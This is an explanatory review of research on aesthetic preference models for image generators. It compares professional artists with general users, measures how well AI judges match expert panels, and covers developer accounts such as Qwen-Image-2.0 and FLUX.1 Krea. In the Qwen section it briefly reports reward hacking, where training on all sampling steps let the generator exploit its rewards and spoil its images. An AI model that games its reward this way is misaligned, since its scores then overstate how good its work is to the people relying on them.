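App users and paid annotators made most of the choices used to train today's preference models, and papers that call their annotators "experts" rarely mean artists. Training on labels from professional artists would produce a different scorer only if artists judge images differently from other people.

Professional artists and general users could differ in what they notice, what they value and how consistently they rate. Suppose a generated picture of a rowing boat has a reflection that points the wrong way. Some raters will give it 8 out of 10 because they miss the fault. Others will see it and still give 8 because they care more about the mood of the scene. Someone else may give it 8 today and 6 tomorrow for no particular reason. A developer can address unnoticed faults by asking raters to look for them, and inconsistency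 by averaging more ratings. If raters value different things, the developer has to decide whose values to use.

### Trained and untrained viewers of art

Psychologists compared ratings from people with and without art training long before image generators existed. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015) had 20 experts and 40 novices rate 100 abstract works and 50 portraits, in a laboratory and in a museum. The experts were artists, art teachers, art students and museum workers. They rated the works higher than the novices did for beauty and "wanting". The groups did not differ in how positive or negative the works made them feel, or in how strong those feelings were. A short lesson on abstract art and portraiture, given to half the novices before the museum visit, changed their preferences only slightly.

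Experts can rate works higher than novices do and still have the same taste. If experts rate every work one point higher, both groups still prefer the same works, so a preference model trained on either group's choices would be the same.

Some earlier experiments that van Paasschen and colleagues review did find that experts and novices had different preferences. In one, novices and graphic design students rated representational pictures above more abstract versions of them, and colour above black and white, while art experts showed neither preference. In another, information about a painting's style increased liking for abstract works among people who knew little about art and reduced it among those who knew a lot. The LAION predictor's low scores for abstract paintings may therefore be partly due to its raters' lack of art training.

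### The effect of an AI label

Artists may also react to the idea that a machine made a picture. In *Who made the paintings*, Gu and Li (2022) told some participants that a system called AlphaART had generated a set of paintings and told others that famous artists had made them. The 143 experts were mainly students and teachers of design or art education at an academy in Guangzhou, China. The 156 non-experts came from the management department of a university in the same city. The table shows how much participants liked the paintings on a scale from 0 to 100.

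| What participants were told | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated the paintings | 59.8 | 67.4 |
| Famous artists made them | 70.5 | 69.3 |

Human artists had made all twelve paintings, so the experts' 11-point drop came from the label rather than the pictures. The non-experts' two-point drop could easily be chance, and a separate test of 106 people without art training found no clear effect either. But the evidence that experts react more strongly than non-experts is thin (p = 0.049). Part of the drop may also reflect the word "famous" rather than human authorship. Since the experiment used no AI images, it can't show how experts would rate them.

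Experts also liked the Western-style paintings more than the Chinese-style ones (67.1 against 63.2), while non-experts preferred the Chinese-style ones (69.7 against 67.0). The study used only twelve paintings, so this difference may not hold more widely. But it suggests that hiring art-school raters, even in China, wouldn't necessarily correct the Western bias that Taylor and colleagues suspect in the LAION predictor.

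Annotators' dislike of AI images probably has little effect on most preference models, because both images in a typical comparison are generated and the dislike counts against both equally. It could affect HPS v3, whose data include real photographs, if annotators can tell which images are real.

### Telling generated images from human art

Many artists can recognize AI-generated images without a label. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) showed each participant 20 images and asked whether a person or an AI had made them. The images covered seven styles, from anime to oil painting, and the AI images came from five generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3. The results exclude "not sure" answers.

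| Group | People | Correct | Human art taken for AI | AI images taken for human art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 177 | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Artists with experience of spotting AI images | 13 | 83% | 21% | 15% |

The professionals found anime, cartoon and fantasy pictures easiest, and for these they relied most on inconsistencies. In their comments on anime, they most often mentioned hands, hair, details, eyes and lines. In fantasy pictures they looked for armour and symbols that should have been symmetrical but weren't. They found oil and acrylic paintings hardest, getting 66% correct.

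Ha and colleagues then asked the 13 experienced artists to examine six AI images that had fooled the most professionals. In a sketch, the artists found lines that matched neither pencil nor charcoal. In a watercolour, they saw white on top of dark paint, which a transparent medium can't produce. In another image, the reflections in a figure's eyes didn't match.

These results are good evidence that professional artists notice more than general users, although effort may explain part of the gap. The artists volunteered through artist groups on social media and spent longer on the images, while the general users were paid crowdworkers.

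Close attention to detail can also lead artists to mistake human work for AI. The experienced artists misjudged about a fifth of the human works this way, only slightly fewer than the other professionals did. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and they took the painter's mistake as a sign of AI. If artists also mark down work that they believe is AI-made, as the Guangzhou experiment suggests, they may penalize some human artists for ordinary mistakes.

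The experienced artists said AI images generally "look too clean, rendered, and detailed". Other people may notice the same polish and like it, but Ha's team didn't ask anyone how much they liked the images.

### Choosing among a generator's outputs

Users of image generators often get several pictures at once and pick one. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared how 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople chose. The artists had worked in the field for 22 years on average, and the researchers matched the two groups on education and on whether English was their first language.

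Participants wrote prompts of up to 30 words for SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. In four trials they tried to reproduce a reference image. In another four they tried to make an image as different as possible from the reference, with the first words of the prompt fixed. After each prompt they had 30 seconds to choose the most suitable of four outputs.

The team measured success by the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the new image and the reference. The artists' copies were closer to the reference by 0.03, and their deliberately different images were further from it by 0.02. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

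Artists and laypeople did not differ significantly in their choices among the four outputs (p = 0.71). This is poor evidence that they share the same taste, because the four outputs were nearly identical, with an average similarity above 0.9. The "best" output was also whichever one CLIP scored as closest to the reference, or furthest from it, rather than the most attractive.

CLIP similarity is also a narrow measure of creativity. By this measure, GPT-4o's prompts led to slightly more original images than the artists' prompts did. But in another experiment, 300 people rated the creativity of 45 AI images for Seli and colleagues and, according to Florida Tech, scored those prompted by professional artists above those prompted by ChatGPT.

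### General users rating artists' work

General users can apparently recognize artists' work without knowing who made it. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (2025; published in *Advanced Science* in 2026), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues asked 27 visual artists and 26 other people to imagine pictures based on abstract shapes and draw one. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on the drawings and had it generate images from the same shapes. Only some of the prompts included a participant's idea.

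A separate group of 255 people rated the resulting 1,000 images without being told where they came from. Each person rated 120 images for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity. On a combined creativity score, the artists' drawings scored 0.42 higher than the non-artists' drawings, 0.51 higher than the AI images based on human ideas, and 0.97 higher than the other AI images. The AI images based on human ideas scored about the same as the non-artists' drawings.

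GPT-4o rated the same images higher overall and distinguished less between them, giving clearly lower scores only to the AI images made without human ideas. A summary from the Computer Vision Center, a research institute, *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research*, reports "unanimity among evaluators", which doesn't fit these results.

Rondini and colleagues compared artists and non-artists as makers of images, not as raters, so their experiment can't show whether artists would have rated the images differently. A single underlying factor accounted for 82% of the variation in raters' answers to five questions. A rating for originality was therefore mostly another measure of overall impression, and asking raters several questions may add little.

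### Favourites and beliefs about who made them

People don't always prefer human work when the labels are hidden. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2024 online test, in which 11,123 people tried to tell 24 pictures by human artists from 26 made with AI. At the end, they were asked for their favourite. Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged its origin, 55.6% had picked an AI picture, although AI pictures made up 52% of the set.

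Differences in the pictures could explain why AI did better here than in Rondini's experiment. People who make AI art submitted the AI pictures for this test, and the organizer removed any with obvious faults. Rondini's AI pictures came from a generator trained to imitate participants' sketches.

People tended to think that a human had made their favourite picture. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to others. The difference was about the same for AI pictures as for human ones.

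People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their own enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. The test can't separate these explanations, partly because people named their favourites last. But the same link appeared in an experiment where 230 people rated each poem before judging who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance that they judged a poem to be human-written by 11.5 percentage points.

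Expertise improved accuracy but didn't weaken the link between liking a picture and calling it human-made. The 379 people who considered themselves art experts judged 66.9% of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.0% for people with no familiarity with art. This gap is about half that between professionals and general users in Ha's study, perhaps because the organizer had removed pictures with malformed hands and similar clues. The experts were 22.8 points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite. The link was much weaker, at 7.4 points, among people who described AI art as their job or greatest passion, but there were only 63 of them.

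### Where professionals agree and disagree

Professionals differ in taste. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (June 2026), Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues asked 28 creative professionals from 13 countries to judge AI output in their own fields. The professionals made roughly 15,000 judgments, consisting of 5,940 choices between pairs, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments. Two of the five fields, advertising and brand design, involve still images. The others are product videos, website landing pages and desktop apps.

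The prompts came from professionals' own work and covered three stages: looking for a design direction (ideation), developing it (mockup) and making final corrections (refinement). For each prompt, the professionals compared the outputs of four unnamed models in pairs. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

The professionals agreed most about faults that anyone could check, such as unreadable text, a confusing layout or a missed instruction, and less about style and mood. One professional called an advertising image by the generator Flux 2 Pro "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Ratings of the image's visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4.

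Hopkins and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters put the outputs in the same order. With five raters per field, random rankings would give about 0.2 on average, so their figures look higher than they are. A simple formula converts W into the average rank correlation between two raters, which is 0 for random rankings:

average correlation = (5W − 1) / 4

| Field | Measure | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
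|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | W | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| | average correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages | W | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |
| | average correlation | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The professionals agreed more about advertising images as their attention moved to details that people could check. Typography came up in 3% of comments at the ideation stage and in about 34% at refinement. Their agreement about landing pages fell. By the refinement stage, all four models produced usable pages, and the professionals increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

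Professionals may agree when some images have visible faults and choose by personal taste when none do, which would explain both patterns. If so, their choices may become harder to predict as generators improve, because fewer comparisons will include an obviously bad image.

Separate ratings can show differences that an overall score would hide. At the refinement stage for advertising images, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image had nearly equal ratings for prompt following (4.00 and 4.03) but different ratings for visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). However, usability and visual appeal ratings were strongly correlated at refinement (0.82), which again suggests that answers to different questions partly reflect one general impression.

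Hopkins and colleagues argue that professional disagreement reflects differences in taste, not error. Their data can't establish this, because they don't report having anyone judge the same pair twice. Suppose a designer who sees a pair again a week later makes the same choice 80% of the time. Two designers with identical taste and the same inconsistency would also agree only 80% of the time. If designers actually agreed on 65% of pairs, inconsistency would account for 20 percentage points of the disagreement and differences in taste for the other 15.

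The panel was small, with about five people and six prompts for each stage in most fields. It included no general users, so the benchmark can't show whether professionals disagree more or less than other people.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how much large groups of professional artists and general users like the same generated images. Ha's team showed both groups the same images but asked only who had made them. Gu and Li asked both groups about liking but used human paintings. The Astral Codex Ten test comes closest, since self-described art experts and everyone else chose favourites from the same 50 pictures. Chen and colleagues compare the groups' accuracy but don't report whether the groups favoured different pictures. The responses are public, so another researcher could check.

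Good evidence shows that artists notice more in generated images than general users do, but the evidence that they value different things comes from paintings, and almost no evidence addresses whether they are more consistent. A single experiment could test all three. Artists and general users would choose between the same unlabelled pairs of generated images, mark any faults they saw, and judge some of the pairs again later. The researchers would then point out the faults each person had missed and ask them to choose again. If general users switched to the artists' choices, the groups would have differed mainly in what they noticed. If general users kept their original choices, the groups would have different priorities, and a developer would have to decide which group the scorer should follow.

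## How closely scorers and AI judges match panels of experts

AI judges can predict the average rating of ordinary people fairly well. In *Undertone* (2026), a panel of vision-language models not trained on the ratings scored 3,000 photographs from the PARA collection. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.835 with the crowd's averages, compared with 0.620 for the LAION predictor. Tests against experts are usually harder, because they ask for a choice between similar pictures and experts often disagree. Matching a panel 60% of the time is therefore a good result if its members match one another only 60% of the time, but a poor one if they nearly always agree.

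### Choosing the best and worst of a set

*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs and six dedicated scorers on 400 tasks. In each task, the model has to pick the best and worst images from a set, which contains about three images on average. The 1,195 images cover fine art, photography and illustration. Ten experts judged each task independently, and their consensus counts as the correct answer.

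All the images in a set share a subject, so a model can't choose a lake at sunset over a hospital corridor just because people generally like pictures of lakes. With three pictures of the same lake, it has to judge things like composition, light and technique.

Each model judges every set three times, with the images in a different random order, and passes only if it picks both the best and the worst image correctly every time. A set of three has six possible combinations of best and worst, so a model that guesses at random each time passes (1/6)³, or about 0.5%, of such tasks. A model that always chooses by an irrelevant feature, such as how blue an image is, passes about one in six, because shuffling doesn't change its answers.

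*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws in the first version of its own benchmark, which lacked such precautions. The better item came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored the same percentage. A program that looked only for telltale words in the file names scored 91.2%. After Wu, Zeng and colleagues randomized the order, all five VLMs they tested still got every pair right in three of the four subject areas, because those pairs were too easy.

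On Feng's benchmark, the best system, reported as Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 26.5% of tasks, while human experts passed 68.9%. Feng and colleagues also found that the models did worst on illustration, were sensitive to the order of the images and became less reliable with larger sets. Part of the gap therefore comes from inconsistency rather than poor taste. A model could be right 64% of the time and still pass only 26% of tasks (0.64³) if its mistakes on the three attempts were independent. If the experts answered each task only once, they also had an easier test.

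These results are for models from spring 2026, and scores were already improving from one generation to the next. *FigmaEval* (November 2026) covers a different task, comparing interface designs made by newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three VLM judges scored the designs against a written rubric, and the resulting preferences matched those of professional designers in 76.6% of comparisons. The designers didn't know which model had made each design. This test is easier than Feng's because guessing between two designs gives 50% agreement and the designs varied widely in quality, with the models' average layout scores ranging from 55% to 88%.

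Perception is probably not the main obstacle for AI judges. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models and five experts questions about generated and real images, including what the images showed, how high their quality was and whether they were real. Gemini 3 Pro beat the best expert by about eight percentage points. The questions did not, however, require ranking three good pictures as a panel would.

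Models can learn some of that ranking from examples. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,000 expert examples, and it came close to the accuracy of an open model with 397 billion parameters.

### How much designers agree

For *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers with 4 to 10 years of experience judged posters, flyers, logos and other designs generated by FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The designers worked in two groups of five, and both groups judged overall preference. One group also judged mood, visual hierarchy (how a design guides the eye), colour harmony and typographic craft, while the other judged whether the colours, layout and text matched the prompt.

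Each of these nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For every prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of the four designs, and the team turned those choices into a ranking. To measure how far two rankings agree, the team used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If one designer ranks four posters A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, they disagree about A and B and about C and D but agree on the other four pairs. Kendall's τ is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

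Zhu and colleagues also calculated tau for existing data on food, films and generated images, using groups of five people and four items to match their own.

| What people ranked | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, by colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 57% |
| Designs, average of the nine criteria | 0.15 | 58% |
| Films | 0.22 | 61% |
| Designs, by whether the text was correct | 0.22 | 61% |
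| Images from the four best generators in HPS v2's test set | 0.30 | 65% |

The designers thus agreed about as much as people do on food or films, and less than HPS v2's annotators did on images. They agreed most about text and layout, which they could check against the prompt. Similarly, professionals in the Human Creativity Benchmark agreed most about visible faults.

An earlier dataset of interface designs, DesignPref, shows similarly weak agreement. According to Zhu and colleagues, its 20 designers made 12,000 comparisons and had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where

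α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If chance alone would make two designers disagree on half the pairs, an alpha of 0.25 means that they disagreed on 37.5%.

Low agreement could mean that designers share a taste but apply it inconsistently, or that they belong to camps with different tastes. Zhu and colleagues tried to tell these apart by counting preference cycles. Suppose three designers rank three posters as follows:

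- first designer: A, B, C;
- second designer: B, C, A;
- third designer: C, A, B.

A panel's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each designer is consistent. Among three designers, for example, two may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. If five rankings of four images were random, 21% of prompts would produce a cycle. In TASTE, 6% to 15% did, depending on the criterion, but the rate was clearly below chance for only four of the nine criteria.

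Cycle rates can't establish the team's conclusion that the designers share a weak common taste and do not form camps. If three designers have one taste and the other two have the opposite taste, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. A scorer trained on the majority's choices works reasonably well for all the designers if they share a taste, but it is regularly wrong for the smaller camp if they form two.

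### Nine existing systems and a small trained model

Zhu and colleagues measured how often existing systems agreed with the majority of the five designers. Guessing gives 0.5.

| System | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.543 |
| Six open VLMs | 0.509 to 0.539 |
| PickScore | 0.522 |
| LAION predictor | 0.499 |

The LAION predictor did worst, at 0.411, on whether the text was correct, which it can't assess without the prompt. *AesCanvas* (2026) found a related weakness in four specialized aesthetic models, which often accepted images that looked good but didn't suit a given context. The image suited the context in 38% of 291 cases, but the models classified it as suitable in 59% to 77%.

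The VLMs in TASTE often contradicted themselves. Each one judged every pair twice, with the images in both orders, and got half a point if its choice changed. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with four billion parameters, changed its choice on 77.5% of pairs and agreed with the designers on 63% of the rest, which gives

0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63 = 0.53

The largest model, with about 33 billion parameters, changed its choice on only 46% of pairs but agreed with the designers on 57% of the rest, for a total of 0.54. The smaller model isn't necessarily a better judge when it is consistent, since it may have been consistent only on the easiest pairs. None of the six VLMs was among the strongest models of the time, so these results don't show how well a leading model would do.

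Zhu and colleagues then trained a small network on the designers' choices, using embeddings from a frozen Qwen model. A version that scored each image separately reached 0.583, and one that took both images as input reached 0.611, perhaps because it could learn rules such as "this one has readable text and that one doesn't". The paired version can't score a single image, so a developer using it as a reward would have to convert its choices into win rates, as Pref-GRPO does.

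The team compares 0.611 with a ceiling of 0.741, which is meant to show how well one designer predicts the panel. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, four agreed on 36.1%, and three agreed on 46.6%. The average share who voted with the majority is therefore

1 × 0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.6 × 0.466 = 0.741

This overstates how well designers predict one another, because each designer's own vote helps to decide the majority. By the same formula, five people tossing coins would score 0.69. A fairer method compares each designer with the other four and gives half a point if those four are tied. On a pair that splits three to two, each of the three then gets half a point and the other two get nothing, an average of 0.3. The result is

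1 × 0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.3 × 0.466 = 0.60

On this measure, the small model predicts the panel about as well as another designer would, and HPS v2.1 scores about 6 points below a designer rather than 20. The small model's score may be slightly too high, because the team used the same held-out pairs to choose the best of several versions.

Even so, the model doesn't judge as a designer does. It was right on only 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed, which a sixth designer would find easiest to predict. A model that learned those clear preferences could predict the majority better than a typical designer.

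### Whether experts should rate or compare

Experts can rank images differently when they score each one separately than when they compare them directly. Feng and colleagues had eight expert annotators do both, and the rankings implied by their scores matched their direct comparisons poorly. The experts also agreed with one another more about the best and worst images when they ranked the images directly.

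*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with PPaint, a collection of 150 Chinese paintings divided equally into flower-and-bird paintings, landscapes and figure paintings. Five experts per category judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each criterion and compared about half of the possible pairs within their category, with ties allowed.

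| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 3,750 | 45,900 |
| Kendall's W | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The last row uses the formula for five raters from the Human Creativity Benchmark. Comparisons gave higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

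The coarse rating scale is a likely cause of the gap in Kendall's W. With 50 paintings and only five possible ratings, an expert has to give many paintings the same rating, even when one is slightly better. A scale from 0 to 100 might therefore close some of the gap. The usual objection to ratings, that people use the scale differently, can't explain the gap because W depends only on the order in which each expert puts the paintings, and an expert who takes a point off every painting produces the same order.

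There were also more comparisons than ratings, because each expert rated a painting once for each quality but compared it with about 24 others. A careless comparison therefore mattered less than a careless rating. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when the number of judgments was equal.

These experts agreed much more than the designers in TASTE, but agreement depends on the pictures as well as the judges. Fifty paintings that range from weak to excellent are easier to rank than four polished posters, so the higher agreement doesn't show that painters have firmer standards than designers.

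Comparisons alone can't show how good a picture is in absolute terms. If experts compared 50 masterpieces with one another, and then did the same with 50 student exercises, the two sets of results could look alike. PPaint therefore uses comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to fix the scale. Paintings that the experts rated almost identically serve as anchors. Each painting gets a strength q from its comparisons, which the formula

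score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

converts to a scale from 1 to 5. The team chooses a and b so that the anchors come out close to their ratings. A painting with aq + b = 0 scores 3, and one with aq + b = 1 scores 3.9. The team calculated q in two ways, with Elo ratings and with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The resulting scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without anchors.

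AI judges also seem to have information about paintings that their ratings don't reflect. When Qwen3-VL-8B rated the paintings directly, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. Zhao and colleagues then had it compare unlabelled paintings, converted its choices into scores and trained the same model to predict those scores. The correlation rose to 0.709, higher than ArtiMuse's and within 0.04 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Training the model on its own ratings raised the correlation only to 0.557. No expert labels went into this training, so the improvement must have come from information the model already had.

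### Training a video scorer on expert labels

*AesRM*, by Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses expert comparisons to train a reward for video generators. The team generated four videos for each of about 20,000 prompts, and experts chose the best and worst using 15 criteria covering colour and lighting, physical soundness and sharpness, and camera work. The team used about 19,000 of the resulting pairs for training and about 2,500 for a benchmark.

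The scorer is a VLM, and general VLMs turned out to lack basic knowledge of photography. InternVL 3.5 identified the type of shot composition, such as a centred subject, in only about 20% of images. The first stage of training therefore used images that experts had labelled for 16 basic attributes, including exposure and light source. This raised accuracy on attributes such as saturation and composition by 27% to 39%. In the second stage, the model learned to compare two videos and give its verdict in a fixed format. The third stage used GRPO to reinforce correct verdicts.

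One version of AesRM also generates explanations for its choices. To create training examples, Han and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' verdicts and brief reasons, and asked it to write a full explanation covering all 15 criteria. Gemini's explanations sometimes justified a verdict with faults that didn't exist, such as severe colour damage in a video that looked normal. ArtiMuse's training critiques were also machine-written, so they could contain invented faults too.

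To filter out hallucinated faults, the team generates several explanations for each pair of videos and combines the parts that agree best with one another. The scores for the separate criteria must also add up to the experts' verdict. This removes faults that Gemini hallucinates in one explanation, but not those it repeats in every explanation.

AesRM did better than earlier scorers on several aesthetic benchmarks and depended less on the order of the videos. Han and colleagues also used it to fine-tune the video generator Wan2.2, and report better colour, more sophisticated lighting and richer detail than with existing aesthetic rewards. The experts' taste may not explain all of these gains, because they also taught the model knowledge that an ordinary viewer could learn to apply when labelling, such as how to recognize backlighting or a centred shot.

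## What developers report about taste in released image models

Some companies that release image generators also rely on people with visual expertise. Meta trained Emu, a 2023 generator, on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 that people who knew photography had picked by hand. Raters preferred the fine-tuned version's images to those from the version before fine-tuning in about 83% of comparisons.

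Few companies publish a comparison like this. Most describe their method and the finished model's ranking, but leave out failed runs and versions trained without the ingredient in question. Their documents are therefore better evidence of the companies' aims than of what made the images look as they do.

### Three rewards for Qwen-Image-2.0

Alibaba's Qwen team gives one of the fuller accounts. In June 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues described how they trained the generator Qwen-Image-2.0 with three rewards, each a VLM fine-tuned on human labels:

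- The alignment reward checks only whether a picture matches its prompt. It looks first at which objects are present and how many, then at their attributes, positions and actions. A picture that fails on objects gets a low score whatever its other qualities.
- The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting, texture and overall coherence.
- The portrait reward covers facial attractiveness, skin and hair, and faults such as a wrong number of fingers.

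The portrait reward's rubric is meant to capture "the standards of human beauty" that a general aesthetic score misses. Mannering's team had found that several preference models favour attractive faces although nobody designed them to, whereas Qwen told its annotators to judge attractiveness. Xu and colleagues don't say whose standards the annotators applied, or whether the generator's faces became younger or whiter, as faces did when Mannering's team tuned generators on other scorers.

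For the aesthetic reward, annotators gave each image two ratings from 1 to 5, one for quality and one for fidelity, which covers correct structure and the absence of artifacts. The prompts for these images came from portrait photographs, although the reward was later used to score landscapes and lighthouses too.

As in DanceGRPO, each image has a separate advantage for each reward, but here the team weights the advantages before adding them. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the kind of prompt, with more weight on the portrait reward for portraits and more on alignment for typography. A weighted sum lets one reward make up for another, although Xu and colleagues call the design layered, with faithfulness to the prompt as the foundation. Suppose alignment has a weight of 0.4 and two other rewards have weights of 0.3 each, and a portrait's advantages are −0.5 for alignment and 1 and 1.5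 for the others. The total is −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.55, so training makes this portrait more likely even though it follows the prompt less well than the average image in its group.

Unusually, the team also describes runs that went wrong. When they trained on all 40 sampling steps, reward hacking spoiled the images within a few iterations. They then trained on only some of the steps, mostly the early, noisy ones that determine the layout. Using classifier-free guidance both to generate images and to update the weights made the images collapse. Without guidance in either stage, the rewards rose steadily, but the model lost its ability to reproduce styles and celebrities' likenesses. The final version uses guidance only to generate the images.

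### What the 78 points measure

Xu and colleagues entered the generator in a public text-to-image leaderboard, where its Elo rating rose from 1115 before the training to 1193 after it. By the usual Elo formula, a 78-point gap means voters would choose the trained version over the original 61% of the time. Ratings rose in all eight sub-categories, most in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91).

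The team also used Qwen-Image-Bench, whose judge is a model trained on more than 130,000 images that 80 professional artists labelled. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Area | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | +2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | +1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | +1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | +4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | +6.72 |

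Aesthetics improved least, although two of the three rewards concern how a picture looks. Perhaps the artists valued qualities missing from the annotators' rubric, which emphasizes clarity and texture. Xu and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the aesthetic or portrait reward, so it's unclear how much those two contributed. The 78 points could come largely from pictures that follow their prompts better.

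### Why ratings may train a better reward

Before settling on ratings, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of VLM once on ratings of single images and once on choices between two images for the same prompt. They then trained a generator with each VLM as the reward. The rating-based reward gave finer texture and fewer faults. Their evidence is a set of example pictures.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies by Feng's and Zhao's teams, in which experts agreed more when they compared pictures than when they rated them. Those studies measured how consistently people ordered a given set of pictures, whereas Xu and colleagues looked at what a generator learns from a scorer trained on the labels. More consistent labels aren't necessarily more informative for that purpose.

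If two pictures of the grey lake both have water that looks like plastic, an annotator who has to choose between them picks the better composition, and the choice contains no information about the water. An annotator who rates them can give both a 2, and give a 4 to a hospital corridor with natural textures. A scorer trained on the ratings can learn from this difference that plastic textures are bad. The Bradley-Terry loss can't use the difference, because it only compares pictures made for the same prompt. Ratings should therefore help most with faults that nearly all generators share. A single rating may be noisier than a single choice, but much of the noise averages out over a large training set.

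Xu and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that ratings record how good an image is on a calibrated scale. Training compares scores only within a group, so the scale itself can't help the generator much, and any benefit has to come from what the scorer has learned to detect.

The experiment changed the annotators' criteria as well as the form of the labels. Annotators who compared images had to consider the match with the prompt first, then distorted structure, then texture, and beauty last. Those who rated images had no such order and didn't judge the match with the prompt. Xu and colleagues reply that good generators usually tie on the first two criteria. This makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it.

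### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

On 31 July 2025, Black Forest Labs released an image generator developed with Krea, which makes creative tools, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. The goal was to avoid the "AI look", which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes mainly as oversaturated texture. Krea also complained of waxy skin, heavily blurred backgrounds and dull composition.

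Krea's explanation, quoted at length in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), is that developers concentrated on measurable abilities, such as drawing a horse riding an astronaut, neglected style, and used the same few scorers to choose training images. Krea found that the LAION predictor strongly favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures, and so passes these preferences on to generators.

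Independent audits support only part of what developers report. The caption audit by Taylor's team fits the preference for women, but the predictor gave portraits lower scores after Xu blurred them or lightened their surroundings. Xu blurred the whole picture, so the blur result doesn't rule out a preference for a sharp face against a soft background.

Krea's other explanation is that developers merge incompatible tastes. Its example is one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a model for either, but a model tuned on both sets of preferences satisfies neither person. This can happen when three users each have a different favourite style but all rank the same inoffensive picture second. That picture beats each favourite by two votes to one, so a scorer trained on the votes ranks it first.

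All three users get their second choice, so "pleases nobody" would overstate the result. A service that knows nothing about its users might reasonably offer that. Krea also limits its argument to taste. It thinks large and varied data help with readable text, anatomy and following the prompt.

Krea wanted to tune a model to one taste, so it needed a generator that hadn't already been tuned to another. Black Forest Labs supplied an early version of FLUX.1-dev that hadn't gone through the usual finishing stages. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a retelling of Krea's post, says that Krea first fine-tuned the model on hand-picked images and on samples from its own earlier generator, Krea-1. It then ran several rounds of preference tuning on choices by annotators who knew the model's weaknesses and worked toward a definite artistic direction.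 Fewer than a million examples were enough for this training.

Krea had also tried public preference datasets, but according to a summary in *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), the mixed preferences brought back simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a narrow range of colour. This is the closest to a controlled test of Krea's theory, but the evidence is the company's own impression of the pictures.

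### Outside tests of Krea's claim

In its announcement, Black Forest Labs says people preferred FLUX.1 Krea to earlier open models and liked it as much as the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro], but doesn't give the margins or the number of raters.

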